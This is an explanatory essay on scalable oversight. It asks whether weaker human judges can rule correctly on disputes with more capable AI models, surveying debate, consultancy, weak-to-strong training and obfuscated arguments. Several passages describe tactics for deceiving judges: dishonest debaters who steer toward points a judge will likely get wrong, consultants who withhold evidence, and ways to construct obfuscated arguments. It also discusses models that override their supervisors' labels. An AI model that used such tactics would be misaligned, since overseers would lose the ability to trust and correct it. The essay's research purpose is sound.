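# Can weaker human judges correctly decide disputes raised by more capable AI models?

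## What it means to judge a dispute correctly

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research concerned with supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than their supervisors. One problem in this area is how to settle disagreements between the system and its supervisor. Suppose a person reads a computer program and labels it safe to run. A more capable AI model reads the same program and disputes the label, pointing to an input that the person had not considered. The correct ruling is to change the label if that input really does cause harm, and to keep it if the model has misread the code. The person has to decide which is true despite understanding the program less well than the model does.

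Disputes like this already come up in practice. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* is a benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, which expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation, announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid, but it held back new scores until people had gone through the problems. The corrected set came out a month later, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, or 42% of the original benchmark. (That figure counts every error Epoch fixed, whoever found it, so it does not give the share of the AI's flags that were right.)

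A *dispute* is a case in which a model's answer differs from the overseer's label, or two models give different answers, and a human must choose. A researcher in the right branch of mathematics can solve a typical FrontierMath problem in several hours, so someone can settle a dispute over it. The harder case involves a *weaker judge*, a person who could not reliably reach the right answer alone and must decide between claims made by a more capable system.

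### Overriding and flagging

Developers steer today's models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which training reinforces the answers that human evaluators rate highly. This works as long as the evaluators can tell good answers from bad ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked what happens when they cannot. The team, at OpenAI, had no superhuman models to experiment on, so it built an analogy out of ordinary ones. It trained a small model on correct labels, had that model label fresh examples (mistakes included), and then trained a much larger model on the small model's labels. For comparison it also trained the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. The measure of success was the share of the gap that the large model recovered:

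performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong accuracy − weak accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − weak accuracy)

A value of 0 means that the large model did no better than its supervisor, and a value of 1 means that the bad labels did not reduce its performance. The large models almost always beat their supervisors, but they also learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that the large model's rate of agreement with its supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which can only happen if the two models share some errors.

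Their most successful remedy on language tasks was an *auxiliary confidence loss*, an extra term in training that rewards the large model for confidence in its own predictions even where they contradict the label. Write *w* for the probability that the weak supervisor gives to an answer, and *s* for the strong model's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. Plain training pulls the strong model toward *w*. The confidence loss pulls it toward a mixture instead:

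target = (1 − α) × *w* + α × *s*

The weight α on *s*, the strong model's own answer, starts at zero and climbs during the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest models and 0.5 for the others. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true, while the strong model is fairly sure it is true, so *s* is 1. Plain training would pull the strong model toward 0.3, and so toward "false". With α at 0.75, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825, and the model keeps its answer. For the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, training with this weighted target raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

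Later tests on smaller, open models showed less benefit. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reported a slight improvement with GPT-2 models. The research group EleutherAI tried several changes to the training recipe across 21 language datasets, and only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of a consistent benefit. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) still starts from the same basic pipeline and loss.

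A model trained this way *overrides* its supervisor. It acts on its own answer instead of the label, without consulting the supervisor. The loss doesn't depend on whether the model or the label is right, so it strengthens mistaken disagreements as readily as correct ones. It helps when the strong model is right more often than the label in the cases where they differ. Burns and colleagues found that the loss did slightly worse than plain training for their smaller students, which had less of an advantage over the supervisor.

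The alternative is *flagging*, where the model reports that it disagrees and leaves the decision to the human. Burns and colleagues did not study this, because their supervisor was a small model with fixed labels and could not be consulted. But they described their approach as complementary to methods in which the supervisor interacts with the strong model to produce better labels, and flagging is one such method. Flagging is attractive because a model that is wrong or has bad intentions does not automatically get its way.

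Giving a person the final say on a model's flags helps only if the person judges them well. If the judge accepts every flag, the labels are the same as if the model had overridden them, but they arrive later and at greater expense. A judge who rejects every flag leaves the labels as they would have been if the model had raised none. Flagging is better than both letting the model override labels and ignoring its flags only when the judge accepts correct flags more readily than incorrect ones.

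A small experiment on proof grading suggests some caution about assuming that the more capable party in a dispute is correct. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) took 40 proofs on which AI judges and a human grader had reached opposite verdicts, and had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, grade them again without seeing either side's marks. Of the 25 proofs that the AI judges had passed and the human had failed, GPT-5.5 sided with the human on 15. The sample is small and GPT-5.5 can be wrong, but by its grading, deferring to the AI judges on all 25 proofs would have produced more errors than siding with the human.

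Some of those disputes depended on conventions, such as whether a contestant at the International Mathematical Olympiad may cite a classical theorem without proving it. Nobody can rule correctly on such a dispute until somebody settles the convention. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) raises a related open question about how an overseer should respond when a system trained with these methods *appears* to be misbehaving. By assumption, the overseer struggles to evaluate the task, so the appearance may come from an error by either the system or the overseer.

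### Who disagrees with whom

*When Models Disagree* (2026), a study of how to classify public comments, includes a case like that of the program reviewer at the start, whose label a model contradicted. A human annotator labelled 40 comments without seeing any model's output. The annotator then saw the different labels that several language models had given each comment, with a supporting quotation for each label, and could keep the original label, switch to a model's label or write a new one. Because the labels were matters of interpretation, the exercise could show whether the annotator changed a label, but not whether the change was correct.

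A judge who already has an answer is also a party to the dispute, and people give up their own answers less easily than a stranger's. This is why Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had each judge state an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 before hearing any argument. Without that step, an experimenter cannot tell whether a judge learned something from the arguments or knew the answer all along.

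A dispute between two models is different because the judge has no label to defend. The standard experimental version is *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two models argue for opposing answers over a fixed number of rounds, each trying to persuade the judge and expose faults in the other's case. The judge then reads the transcript and picks an answer. In some versions, the judge can also question the debaters between rounds.

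Finally, a single model may make a claim that nobody opposes. Researchers study this through *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer the experimenter assigns, which is correct half the time, and the judge questions the model before deciding whether to believe it. The judge must find any flaw in the argument without help, whereas in a debate the opposing model has an incentive to point it out. Most experiments use consultancy as the baseline for evaluating debate.

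None of these settings quite matches the program reviewer's situation. As in consultancy, there is no opposing advocate when one model flags a label, but the judge already has a label of their own. A consultant on the wrong side argues for a falsehood because an experimenter told it to, whereas a model that wrongly flags a label in good faith has usually made a mistake it cannot detect. We would need empirical evidence to know whether honest mistakes are easier to catch than deliberate advocacy.

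### Ways of being weaker

A judge may be weaker because they lack *information*, as when the model has read a document that the judge could easily understand but has not seen. Much of the research on debate creates this gap using QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long stories. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters could read the story, but the judges saw only the question, two candidate answers, the arguments, and any passages the debaters quoted. A software tool checked each quotation against the story and marked whether it was verified, so judges did not have to trust the debaters to quote accurately.

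A judge may instead lack *knowledge*. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used questions from MMLU, a benchmark drawn largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. Many of the questions call for specialised knowledge that most people do not have. The study also used QuALITY, but participants could open the story and had five minutes for a text that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, so they lacked information. Carro and colleagues wrote claims about ten scientific and technological developments that the public knows little about, such as mirror life, and recruited judges with no expertise in them.

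Or the judge may lack *reasoning skill*. A judge who has all the relevant information and knows the definitions may still be unable to follow the argument or spot the step where it fails. Burns and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human overseer who could open every file still could not certify that the code was safe.

The distinction between missing information, knowledge and reasoning skill matters because each gap closes differently. A verified quotation can supply the information a judge was missing. Knowledge is harder to supply, since a fact from biochemistry may rest on several others that the judge also lacks, and there may be no text to check it against. Nobody can teach reasoning skill in a short exchange, although a helpful model might break an argument into steps small enough for the judge to check. So success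 in judging disputes about a story the judge cannot read does not necessarily carry over to hard proofs. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that a future model may outdo its supervisor in ways other than having read more. For this reason, Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no privileged text and relied on a debater model that outscores the AI judges on standard benchmarks. They concede that benchmark scores are a limited measure of who is weaker, though a broader one than access to a text.

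### Measuring a judge

We can only check whether a judge ruled correctly if someone knows the right answer. In *sandwiching*, an experimental design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, researchers choose a task on which a model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts try to get good answers out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts assess how well they did only at the end. Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by using questions with known answers, so an answer key replaced the experts.

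Two numbers describe how a judge treats a model's claims when an answer key shows which claims are correct. *Acceptance when right*, or *h*, is the share of the model's correct claims that the judge accepts. *Acceptance when wrong*, or *f*, is the share of its incorrect claims that the judge accepts, which measures the judge's *over-reliance* on the model. The judge's *discrimination*, *h* − *f*, is how much more often the judge accepts correct claims than incorrect ones.

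Accuracy follows from these. The judge rules correctly by accepting a correct claim, which happens at rate *h*, or by rejecting an incorrect one, which happens at rate 1 − *f*. If correct and incorrect claims are equally common, each rate counts for half:

accuracy = ½(*h* + 1 − *f*) = ½ + ½(*h* − *f*)

Only discrimination lifts a judge above a coin flip. Here are five imaginary judges, all facing equal numbers of correct and incorrect claims:

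| Judge | *h* | *f* | Claims accepted overall | Discrimination | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts nearly everything | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 points | 50% |
| Rejects nearly everything | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 points | 50% |
| Cautious | 60% | 30% | 45% | 30 points | 65% |
| Trusting | 80% | 50% | 65% | 30 points | 65% |
| Discerning | 80% | 20% | 50% | 60 points | 80% |

The judge who accepts 90% of everything accepts 90% of the model's good corrections and 90% of its errors. If a new feature, such as an explanation attached to each claim, turned the cautious judge into the trusting one, people would agree with the model far more often (65% of the time, up from 45%) but would be no better at telling when it was right. A study that reported only the agreement rate, or only *h*, would show this as an improvement.

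The equal split is a simplifying assumption. When a model is right much more often than it is wrong, *h* counts for more than *f*, so the trusting judge scores higher than the cautious one even if their discrimination is equal.

Consultancy experiments usually use an equal split by design. Khan and colleagues run every question twice, with the consultant arguing once for the correct answer and once for the incorrect answer, and average the judge's accuracy over the two runs, which amounts to the formula above. A judge who always believes the consultant therefore scores 50%.

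In a debate between a correct and an incorrect answer, the judge cannot accept both, so whenever the judge rejects the correct debater, the incorrect one wins. This means that *f* equals 1 − *h*, accuracy equals *h*, and discrimination is twice the accuracy minus one. For example, a debate judge who is right 60% of the time accepts 60% of correct claims and 40% of incorrect ones, a discrimination of 20 points. A lazy judge can still use a rule of thumb, such as always choosing whoever speaks first. To keep such habits from favouring one answer, Khan and colleagues showed their AI judges each debate twice, with the order of the debaters swapped.

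## The case that a weaker judge can decide correctly

Optimists about scalable oversight think that people can rule correctly on questions they could never have answered alone, as long as a capable opponent argues the other side. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, made the original case as part of a proposal for training AI systems. The argument goes like this:

1. Recognising a right answer is easier than producing one.
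2. An opponent who knows as much as the claimant will point out the claimant's errors.
3. It is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.
4. So the judge has to settle only one small point, and not the whole question.

### Checking an answer and finding one

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) states that "it is easier to verify a solution than to find one." Anyone can see whether a robot landed a backflip, though few people could steer it through one. Similarly, finding the prime factors of a huge number may take years, but multiplying them together to check the result takes a moment.

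Irving and colleagues acknowledge that an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the judge to notice. A second AI system could point it out, but the judge may be unable to tell whether the alleged flaw is real, so the objection must also be open to challenge, and so on. They propose debate as the natural end of this regress, with two systems answering each other until the judge reaches a point they can decide.

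The premise would fail for a class of questions if people who saw the best argument for the right answer and the best argument for a wrong one chose no better than chance. Being able to read the whole answer doesn't make checking reliable. The human in the proof-grading experiment could read every line of each proof and still rejected some that GPT-5.5 marked as correct.

### The debate game

In the 2018 version of debate, the debaters choose their own answers to a question and then take turns making short statements. The judge then picks a winner, and might be told to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. Only one debater can win, so neither gains by letting the other's mistakes pass. Developers would train a model by having it debate a copy of itself many times. Afterwards they could skip the debate and use the model's opening answer, since training would have taught it to open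 with answers that hold up when challenged.

Neither debater has to lie, and both may give the same answer. Experimenters usually assign one side a false answer anyway, to test whether an honest debater can beat a liar. If an honest debater can beat any liar, a model that learns to win will learn to be honest.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she resigns and Bali wins. The game continues even if the judge feels sure, because the judge might have felt sure of Bali before hearing about the passport, and of Alaska before hearing about the expedited service.

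Alice and Bob's debate left out many considerations, such as beaches and the weather in February. All the statements they could have made, with every possible reply, form a branching tree. The full reason for preferring Bali is the whole tree, which is too big for anyone to read. A debate follows a single path through it, and that path can stand in for the rest because each debater chose the branch that was best for their own side. If Alice had had a stronger objection than the passport, she would have used it, so when the passport objection fails, the judge can infer that her other objections would have failed too. This is also why a debater who drops one line of argument for another has to lose. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she would have been admitting that she couldn't defend Alaska.

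Similarly, a beginner at the board game Go can't tell whether a professional's move is good, but can count the score at the end of a game between two professionals. The winner is likely to be the better player.

### An opponent who knows as much

If a debater makes a claim and an equally well-informed opponent, who would benefit from discrediting it, doesn't challenge it, the claim is probably sound. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used this idea in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* to explain why, in disputes over QuALITY stories, human consultants quoted more of the story per round than human debaters did. They suggested that a consultant with no opponent relies on evidence because judges have no reason to trust the consultant's word, whereas a debater's claim gains credibility when the opponent can't refute it.

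Irving and colleagues acknowledge that debate requires debaters of about equal strength, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. Having a model debate a copy of itself solves that problem, but the two copies share blind spots, so neither will challenge a false belief they both hold. The debaters also need to know more than the judge. Carro and colleagues cite a finding by Elasky and colleagues (2026) that debate helps only when the debaters classify answers better than the judge does.

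Even a well-informed opponent can miss things. Michael and colleagues reviewed the debates their judges got wrong, roughly two dozen out of 154, and noted the causes, often several per debate. In 46% of them the honest debater overlooked important evidence in the story, and in 21% the honest debater didn't respond to the other side's case. In 38% the honest debater made a clear argument that the judge didn't take in. Optimists expect honest debaters to overlook less as models improve, but Michael and colleagues point out that dishonest debaters would improve too.

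A direct test would be to plant known errors in one side's case and measure what share the opponent points out. The premise would be in doubt if that share stayed low, or fell as both debaters became more capable and the planted errors became subtler. Training could also make debaters worse at exposing errors. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both agents become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to an agent that starts lying again.

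The optimists' argument applies to a single model that flags a human's label only if the overseer brings in a second model to defend the label.

### Lying and refuting lies

The proposal depends most on the claim that, in a debate, lying is harder than refuting a lie. The reasoning is that a lie has to be consistent with everything that is true, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency.

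Irving and colleagues tested this informally with a photograph that the debaters could see and the judge could not, and the honest debater usually won. Each debater could say anything but reveal only one pixel. Suppose the picture shows a cat and Bob has to claim that it shows a dog. Alice marks a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit that it is an eye, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue to the top or bottom of the rectangle, and there is no green there. Bob then has to invent something about those pixels, and each invention gives Alice more to attack. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, and Alice reveals it.

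They also ran a formal version with machines in every role. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from a handful of bright pixels. Given six pixels at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate, an honest player and a liar took turns choosing which six pixels to reveal. When the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. Comparing these figures slightly overstates the benefit of debate, because the judge was now choosing between two digits instead of ten, although the liar could use whichever of the nine false digits worked best. In a version without the commitment, the honest player won 74.4% of the time. This is a smaller gain over 59.4% but a fairer comparison, because the judge still chose among all ten digits and any wrong guess counted as a win for the liar.

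The lies that succeeded clustered on the digits 8 and 9. It was easy, for example, to pass off a 5 as an 8, because the players could reveal only bright pixels and the honest player had no way to show the dark gap where an 8 would have had a stroke. A lie was easy to refute only when the rules let the honest player show the evidence against it.

On other questions, the truth may be harder to argue. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a theoretical analysis, describes questions on which one side needs more complex arguments than the other, and debates in which every new argument swings the judge, so that whoever speaks last wins. A dishonest debater may also stall until the judge runs out of patience and goes with a first impression. Irving and colleagues add the case of a process with random steps, where a liar could claim that a thousand coin tosses all came up heads.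 The sequence is extremely unlikely, but no single toss is suspicious, so an opponent who may challenge only one step has nothing to challenge.

The premise is false for a given kind of question if skilled liars persuade the judge at least as often as skilled honest debaters do. An easier check is for the experimenter to ask for the judge's opinion after every statement. If that opinion is still swinging at the end of the debate, the premise may be false. Khan and colleagues, among others, have since tested the premise with stories that the judge has not read.

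### Narrowing a dispute to one point

One debate that Khan and colleagues published shows how a disagreement over a long story can narrow to a single event. The judge must choose between two answers to the question of who Teena is and what role she plays in the first two chapters. Both answers describe her as the friend and neighbour of a boy called Eddie, who goes on a hike with her. In one, they look for uranium, find no trace of radioactivity and have lunch. In the other, Eddie spends the hike teaching her about isotopes. The judge hasn't read the story, but can already see that the decision depends only on what happened on the hike.

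In the opening round, the first debater quotes Eddie insisting that there must be uranium nearby and, after a morning's search, telling Teena they might as well call it a day. The second debater quotes a passage in which Eddie explains how atomic scientists make ordinary elements radioactive. A judge who heard only the second debater could easily believe in the isotope lesson, since Eddie does give one. A judge who sees both sets of quotations only has to decide when he gives it.

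The first debater then says that the explanation comes at dinner, well after the hike, and quotes Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is. The dispute about two chapters has now narrowed to one sentence, which the judge can read in a few seconds.

In that sentence, someone asks Eddie to explain so that "we" can understand, which fits badly with a private lesson on a hillside. But it doesn't strictly settle the matter, because the quoted words don't mention dinner or say who is speaking. On those points, the judge has only the debater's word and the knowledge that the opponent also has the story and could quote the surrounding lines if the claim were false. The narrowing works because the judge can rely on the opponent to contest false claims about what the quotation leaves out.

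Michael and colleagues found that their human debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, so a judge can often do without the rest. This is easier because a story contains passages that count decisively for one side. Many conclusions rest instead on a lot of weak evidence. One debater could summarise that evidence and the other could attack a single part of the summary, but Irving and colleagues are unsure that this gives the right result unless the pieces of evidence combine in some simple way, such as by addition.

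The last remaining point may also be one the judge can't understand. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is in a certain lemma. Bob says that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem, and they continue until they disagree about one inference. The judge may not know what a "functor" is, but may still be able to see that a statement about functors follows from three others that both debaters accept. Alice can't keep raising new objections, because she committed herself to the location of the *first* mistake. Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy, and they ask whether people can reliably check logic full of words they don't understand. Researchers could test this by giving people such steps in isolation. If people did no better on these steps than on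 the original question, narrowing the dispute would not have helped.

### What the mathematics proves

Irving and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument for how far a dispute can be narrowed. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 prime numbers below 100, when there are 25. Bob asks her to split the total, and she says 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 upwards. The first figure is correct, so Bob challenges the second, and she has to split that too. Since the parts must add up to a false total, at least one of them is always false, and Bob keeps choosing a false one. After seven challenges, Alice might be left claiming that 91 is prime. The judge, who could not have counted the primes unaided, only has to notice that 91 is 7 × 13. Each challenge halves the range, so a range of a million numbers would take only about 20 challenges.

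To state the general result, replace the human judge with a computer program *H* that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, *H* can answer only fairly easy questions. If Alice may offer it a piece of evidence *x*, it can also handle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. If Bob may then reply with *y*, Alice wins when

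∃*x* ∀*y* : *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

In words, there is something Alice can say about the question *q* such that, whatever Bob replies, the judge sides with her. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. When the number of turns can also grow as a power of the question's length, debate with optimal play can decide every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves, which no one expects a polynomial-time program to manage alone.

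In the 2018 game the judge sees the whole debate, even if only the last step needs checking. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how little the judge could get away with reading. They use a method called cross-examination. Think of a computation as a network of *s* simple gates, each of which turns two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, which takes log₂ *s* bits, and then three more bits, namely the output that Alice claimed for that gate and its two inputs:

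bits read = log₂ *s* + 3

For a computation with about a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits. The same method can be applied to the judge's own work. Alice writes out every step by which the judge would have reached a verdict on an ordinary debate, and Bob points to one faulty step. The judge therefore needs to read only a handful of bits to decide any question that a debate of reasonable length can settle, and that number grows with the logarithm of the question's length.

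These proofs assume debaters who have unlimited computing power and always make the best move, and a judge who has limited time but never makes a mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that researchers have extended similar guarantees to debaters with limited computing power. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results as "analogies only", and real debates could differ from them in several ways. For example, a real Bob may know that Alice's conclusion is false but be unable to find the faulty step in a long, tangled case. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

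A real judge also makes mistakes, and when a dispute is reduced to one point, a mistake on that point makes the verdict wrong, however good the rest of the debate was. A dishonest debater therefore has good reason to steer the debate toward a point the judge is likely to get wrong. Random mistakes might cancel out over many debates, but a dishonest debater can exploit predictable ones. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues (2026) showing that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win.

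### Whether people are good enough judges

The theorems don't establish whether people judge well enough for honesty to be the winning strategy. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued that this is an empirical question about human psychology. A biased judge who changes their mind when someone points out the bias could reach better verdicts through debate than they would alone. But if the judge accepts whatever confirms the bias, the debaters would learn to supply more of what confirms it. Debate may lead to the truth only if the judge's ability is above some threshold, and magnify the judge's faults if it is below. Irving and Askell did not know which side of the threshold people are on, and they admitted that the threshold itself is only an intuition.

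AI systems of the time couldn't sustain a debate in ordinary language, so researchers proposed that people play the debaters as well. In a fair test, the experimenter must know the true answer, the judge must not, and the false answer must be plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, and a full proof must be too long to fit into the debate. The judge must be able to check at least some facts, because nobody can usefully debate a coin toss that only the debaters saw. The dishonest debater must also not reveal the lie by, say, taking longer to reply.

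Irving and Askell's own trials with experts were informal. In one, two debaters who knew theoretical computer science argued over a technical question in front of a layperson, who picked the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater didn't realise this and so never corrected it. In the next trial, on how fast quantum computers can solve a certain kind of logic problem, the judge could ask questions throughout. Every judge identified the honest debater, including several who only read the transcript. Two debates prove very little, but the first shows that a debater can narrow a dispute perfectly and still lose if the judge has misunderstood the question, however easy the final point is to judge.

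Good results in experiments like these are harder to interpret than bad ones. Judges need to cope with the best possible liar, and most people have little practice at building a false but consistent case about their own field. If the honest side wins, the liar may just have been bad at lying. Michael and colleagues raise the same worry about their debates, in which the dishonest side may have missed strategies that would have worked. If a competent honest debater lost to an amateur liar, that would be much stronger evidence than a win, because a more capable liar could presumably do at least as well.

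## The case that judges follow persuasion, and the view that they can decide only what they can check

Sceptics doubt that judges can decide the small final question as reliably as the optimists need them to. They argue that whether an argument convinces people depends only partly on whether it is true, and that a more capable model controls much of what the judge sees. They also argue that some false arguments contain an error that neither the judge nor the honest opponent can find. Several of these sceptics also work on debate, including Christiano, who helped propose it and later helped document how it fails.

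### Persuasion and truth

In 29% of the wrongly judged debates that Michael and colleagues reviewed, the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition the judge held. The judge ended the debate after one round in 25% and relied on superficial features of the debaters' behaviour in 13%.

A judge can also decide wrongly after reading a correct refutation. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) reviews 24 debates that an AI judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, decided incorrectly. Twelve came from ProntoQA, a set of logical reasoning problems. In 11 of these the judge made a logical error, and the honest debater had often identified the flaw in the dishonest argument. The other 12 came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. In half of those the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by interpreting it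 to suit the false answer.

These reviews cover only wrong verdicts, so they show how judges fail but not how often. Still, they suggest that exposing a lie is not always enough to defeat it, because the judge also has to recognise that the lie has been exposed, and a judge who lacks reasoning skill may not.

A single adviser also has an advantage because the judge depends on the adviser for evidence. Khan and colleagues point out that a judge who sees no evidence against a consultant's answer can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies judges got wrong, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant. A model that flags a human's label has similar power because it chooses which lines of the program to mention. An opponent who has read the same program can supply what the first model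 left out, but only if the opponent can find it.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can locate

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described debates between people, with human judges, on physics questions about icebergs, trains on circular tracks and the like. The team changed the rules to stop tricks that dishonest debaters used. For instance, a debater could make a vague statement and later give it whichever meaning was convenient. The new rules let the opponent question a saved copy of that debater that didn't know how the debate had continued, and quote any contradictions to the judge.

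None of the new rules dealt with obfuscated arguments, where both debaters know the conclusion is false but neither knows which few of the many steps are wrong.

Suppose Alice has to argue, falsely, that 8,051 is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a divisor between 2 and its square root, which here is just under 90. So Alice makes 88 claims: 2 doesn't divide 8,051, 3 doesn't divide it, and so on up to 89. Her conclusion would follow if all 88 were true, but exactly one is false, because 8,051 is 83 × 97. Bob knows she is wrong somewhere, because quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without revealing what divides it. But he can't tell which claim is false until he does the divisions.

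Bob can easily do them for 8,051. Barnes and Christiano's example is RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Bob can still run the quick test, but Alice can claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. At least one of those claims is false, but if Bob could reliably tell which, he could factor the number. When Alice miscounted the primes below 100, Bob won because he could see which half of her total was wrong. With RSA-2048, he has to guess every time she splits the range.

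The judge is no better off. Suppose the judge has time to check 20 random steps of a 1,000-step argument. All 20 will be correct if the argument is sound, but they will also be correct 98% of the time if it contains one flaw. A judge who accepts every argument that passes this check has an *h* of 100% and an *f* of 98%, so their discrimination is two points. The debaters don't help much either, because in both cases one says there is probably a flaw somewhere and the other says there probably isn't.

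A judge who rejected all long arguments would also reject honest ones. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments about physics, and each had about 30 claims when less than half complete. An error in any of many claims could undermine the whole argument, so the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim for the honest side to win. If 30 independent claims are each 99% likely to be true, there is a 74% chance that all of them are. At 96% each, the chance falls to 29%.

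Honest arguments become this long because experts often can't show others how they know something. A physicist may be justifiably confident in an answer after seeing many similar problems, but an argument that a layperson could follow step by step would be far longer than the physicist's own reasoning and might look nothing like it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* similarly argues that a computation that is short for a model may be too long to write out in steps that a human can judge.

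Barnes and Christiano also describe how to construct obfuscated arguments. The dishonest debater picks a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest debater would say. The dishonest debater argues that it supports their answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, they have either reached a claim that is true or made so many false assumptions that they can defend almost anything.

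This also weakens the mathematical case for debate. The PSPACE result assumed that debaters have unlimited computing power and so can always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with limited debaters, we can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, roughly those with a complete proof that a debater could write out and a checker could verify.

Skilled people can use obfuscation, but it is unclear what share of real disputes it would decide. Barnes and Christiano could apparently construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they studied, but they didn't report how many verdicts the tactic won. They found its value less obvious in free-form debate, where a liar has simpler options such as changing the subject. They also doubted that the RSA-2048 example would cause real trouble, because the honest debater might persuade the judge that finding factors is much harder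 than spotting a mistake in a proof.

### Making the liar find the flaw

One way to avoid obfuscation is to make debaters write out their whole argument in a form that a human can judge, but this gives up the main attraction of debate, which is that the judge needs only a small part. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, instead change what each debater has to do:

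1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and breaks her case for it into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely he thinks each subclaim is to be true. He doesn't have to find the flaw.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. She breaks that subclaim into smaller ones, and Bob gives probabilities for those. If they imply a different probability for the subclaim from the one he gave before, Alice gains if she predicted the direction of the change and loses if she got it wrong.
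5. This repeats until the last round, when a human judges what remains and the rules compare Bob's probability with the human's verdict.

Take the 88 claims about 8,051 again. Bob says that exactly one of them is false and that he has no idea which, so he gives each an 87 in 88 chance of being true. This is consistent with his being certain that Alice's conclusion is false. If Alice picks a claim at random and says that Bob's probability is too low, she gains 1/88 if the claim is true and loses 87/88 if it is false. On average she gains nothing:

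(87/88 × 1/88) − (1/88 × 87/88) = 0

Alice could profit only by knowing more about where the flaw is than Bob's probabilities reflect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Bob can draw on Alice's abilities, he can choose probabilities that, on average, she can't distinguish from the truth. Alice therefore earns almost nothing by lying.

A dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against an honest Alice. Suppose the number is 8,053, which is prime. Alice makes the same 88 claims about it, and this time they are all true. Bob again says that exactly one is false. He is denying a true conclusion, but the probability he gives each claim is only about one percentage point too low, so Alice earns very little by exposing him.

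For this reason, Brown-Cohen and colleagues can guarantee that honesty pays only for *stable* arguments. Let ε be the largest chance that any one subclaim turns out differently. An argument is ρ-stable if

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

For the 88 claims, ρ is 88, because a 1 in 88 chance of error in each can be enough to make it certain that the conclusion is overturned. Arguments that rest on a lot of separate evidence have a lower ρ. Suppose 8 of 12 trials found that a drug works. Two of those eight results would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. Bob can't be certain that the majority is mistaken unless he gives at least one of the eight a 25% chance of being wrong, so here ρ is 4, and Alice can profit from an error that large.

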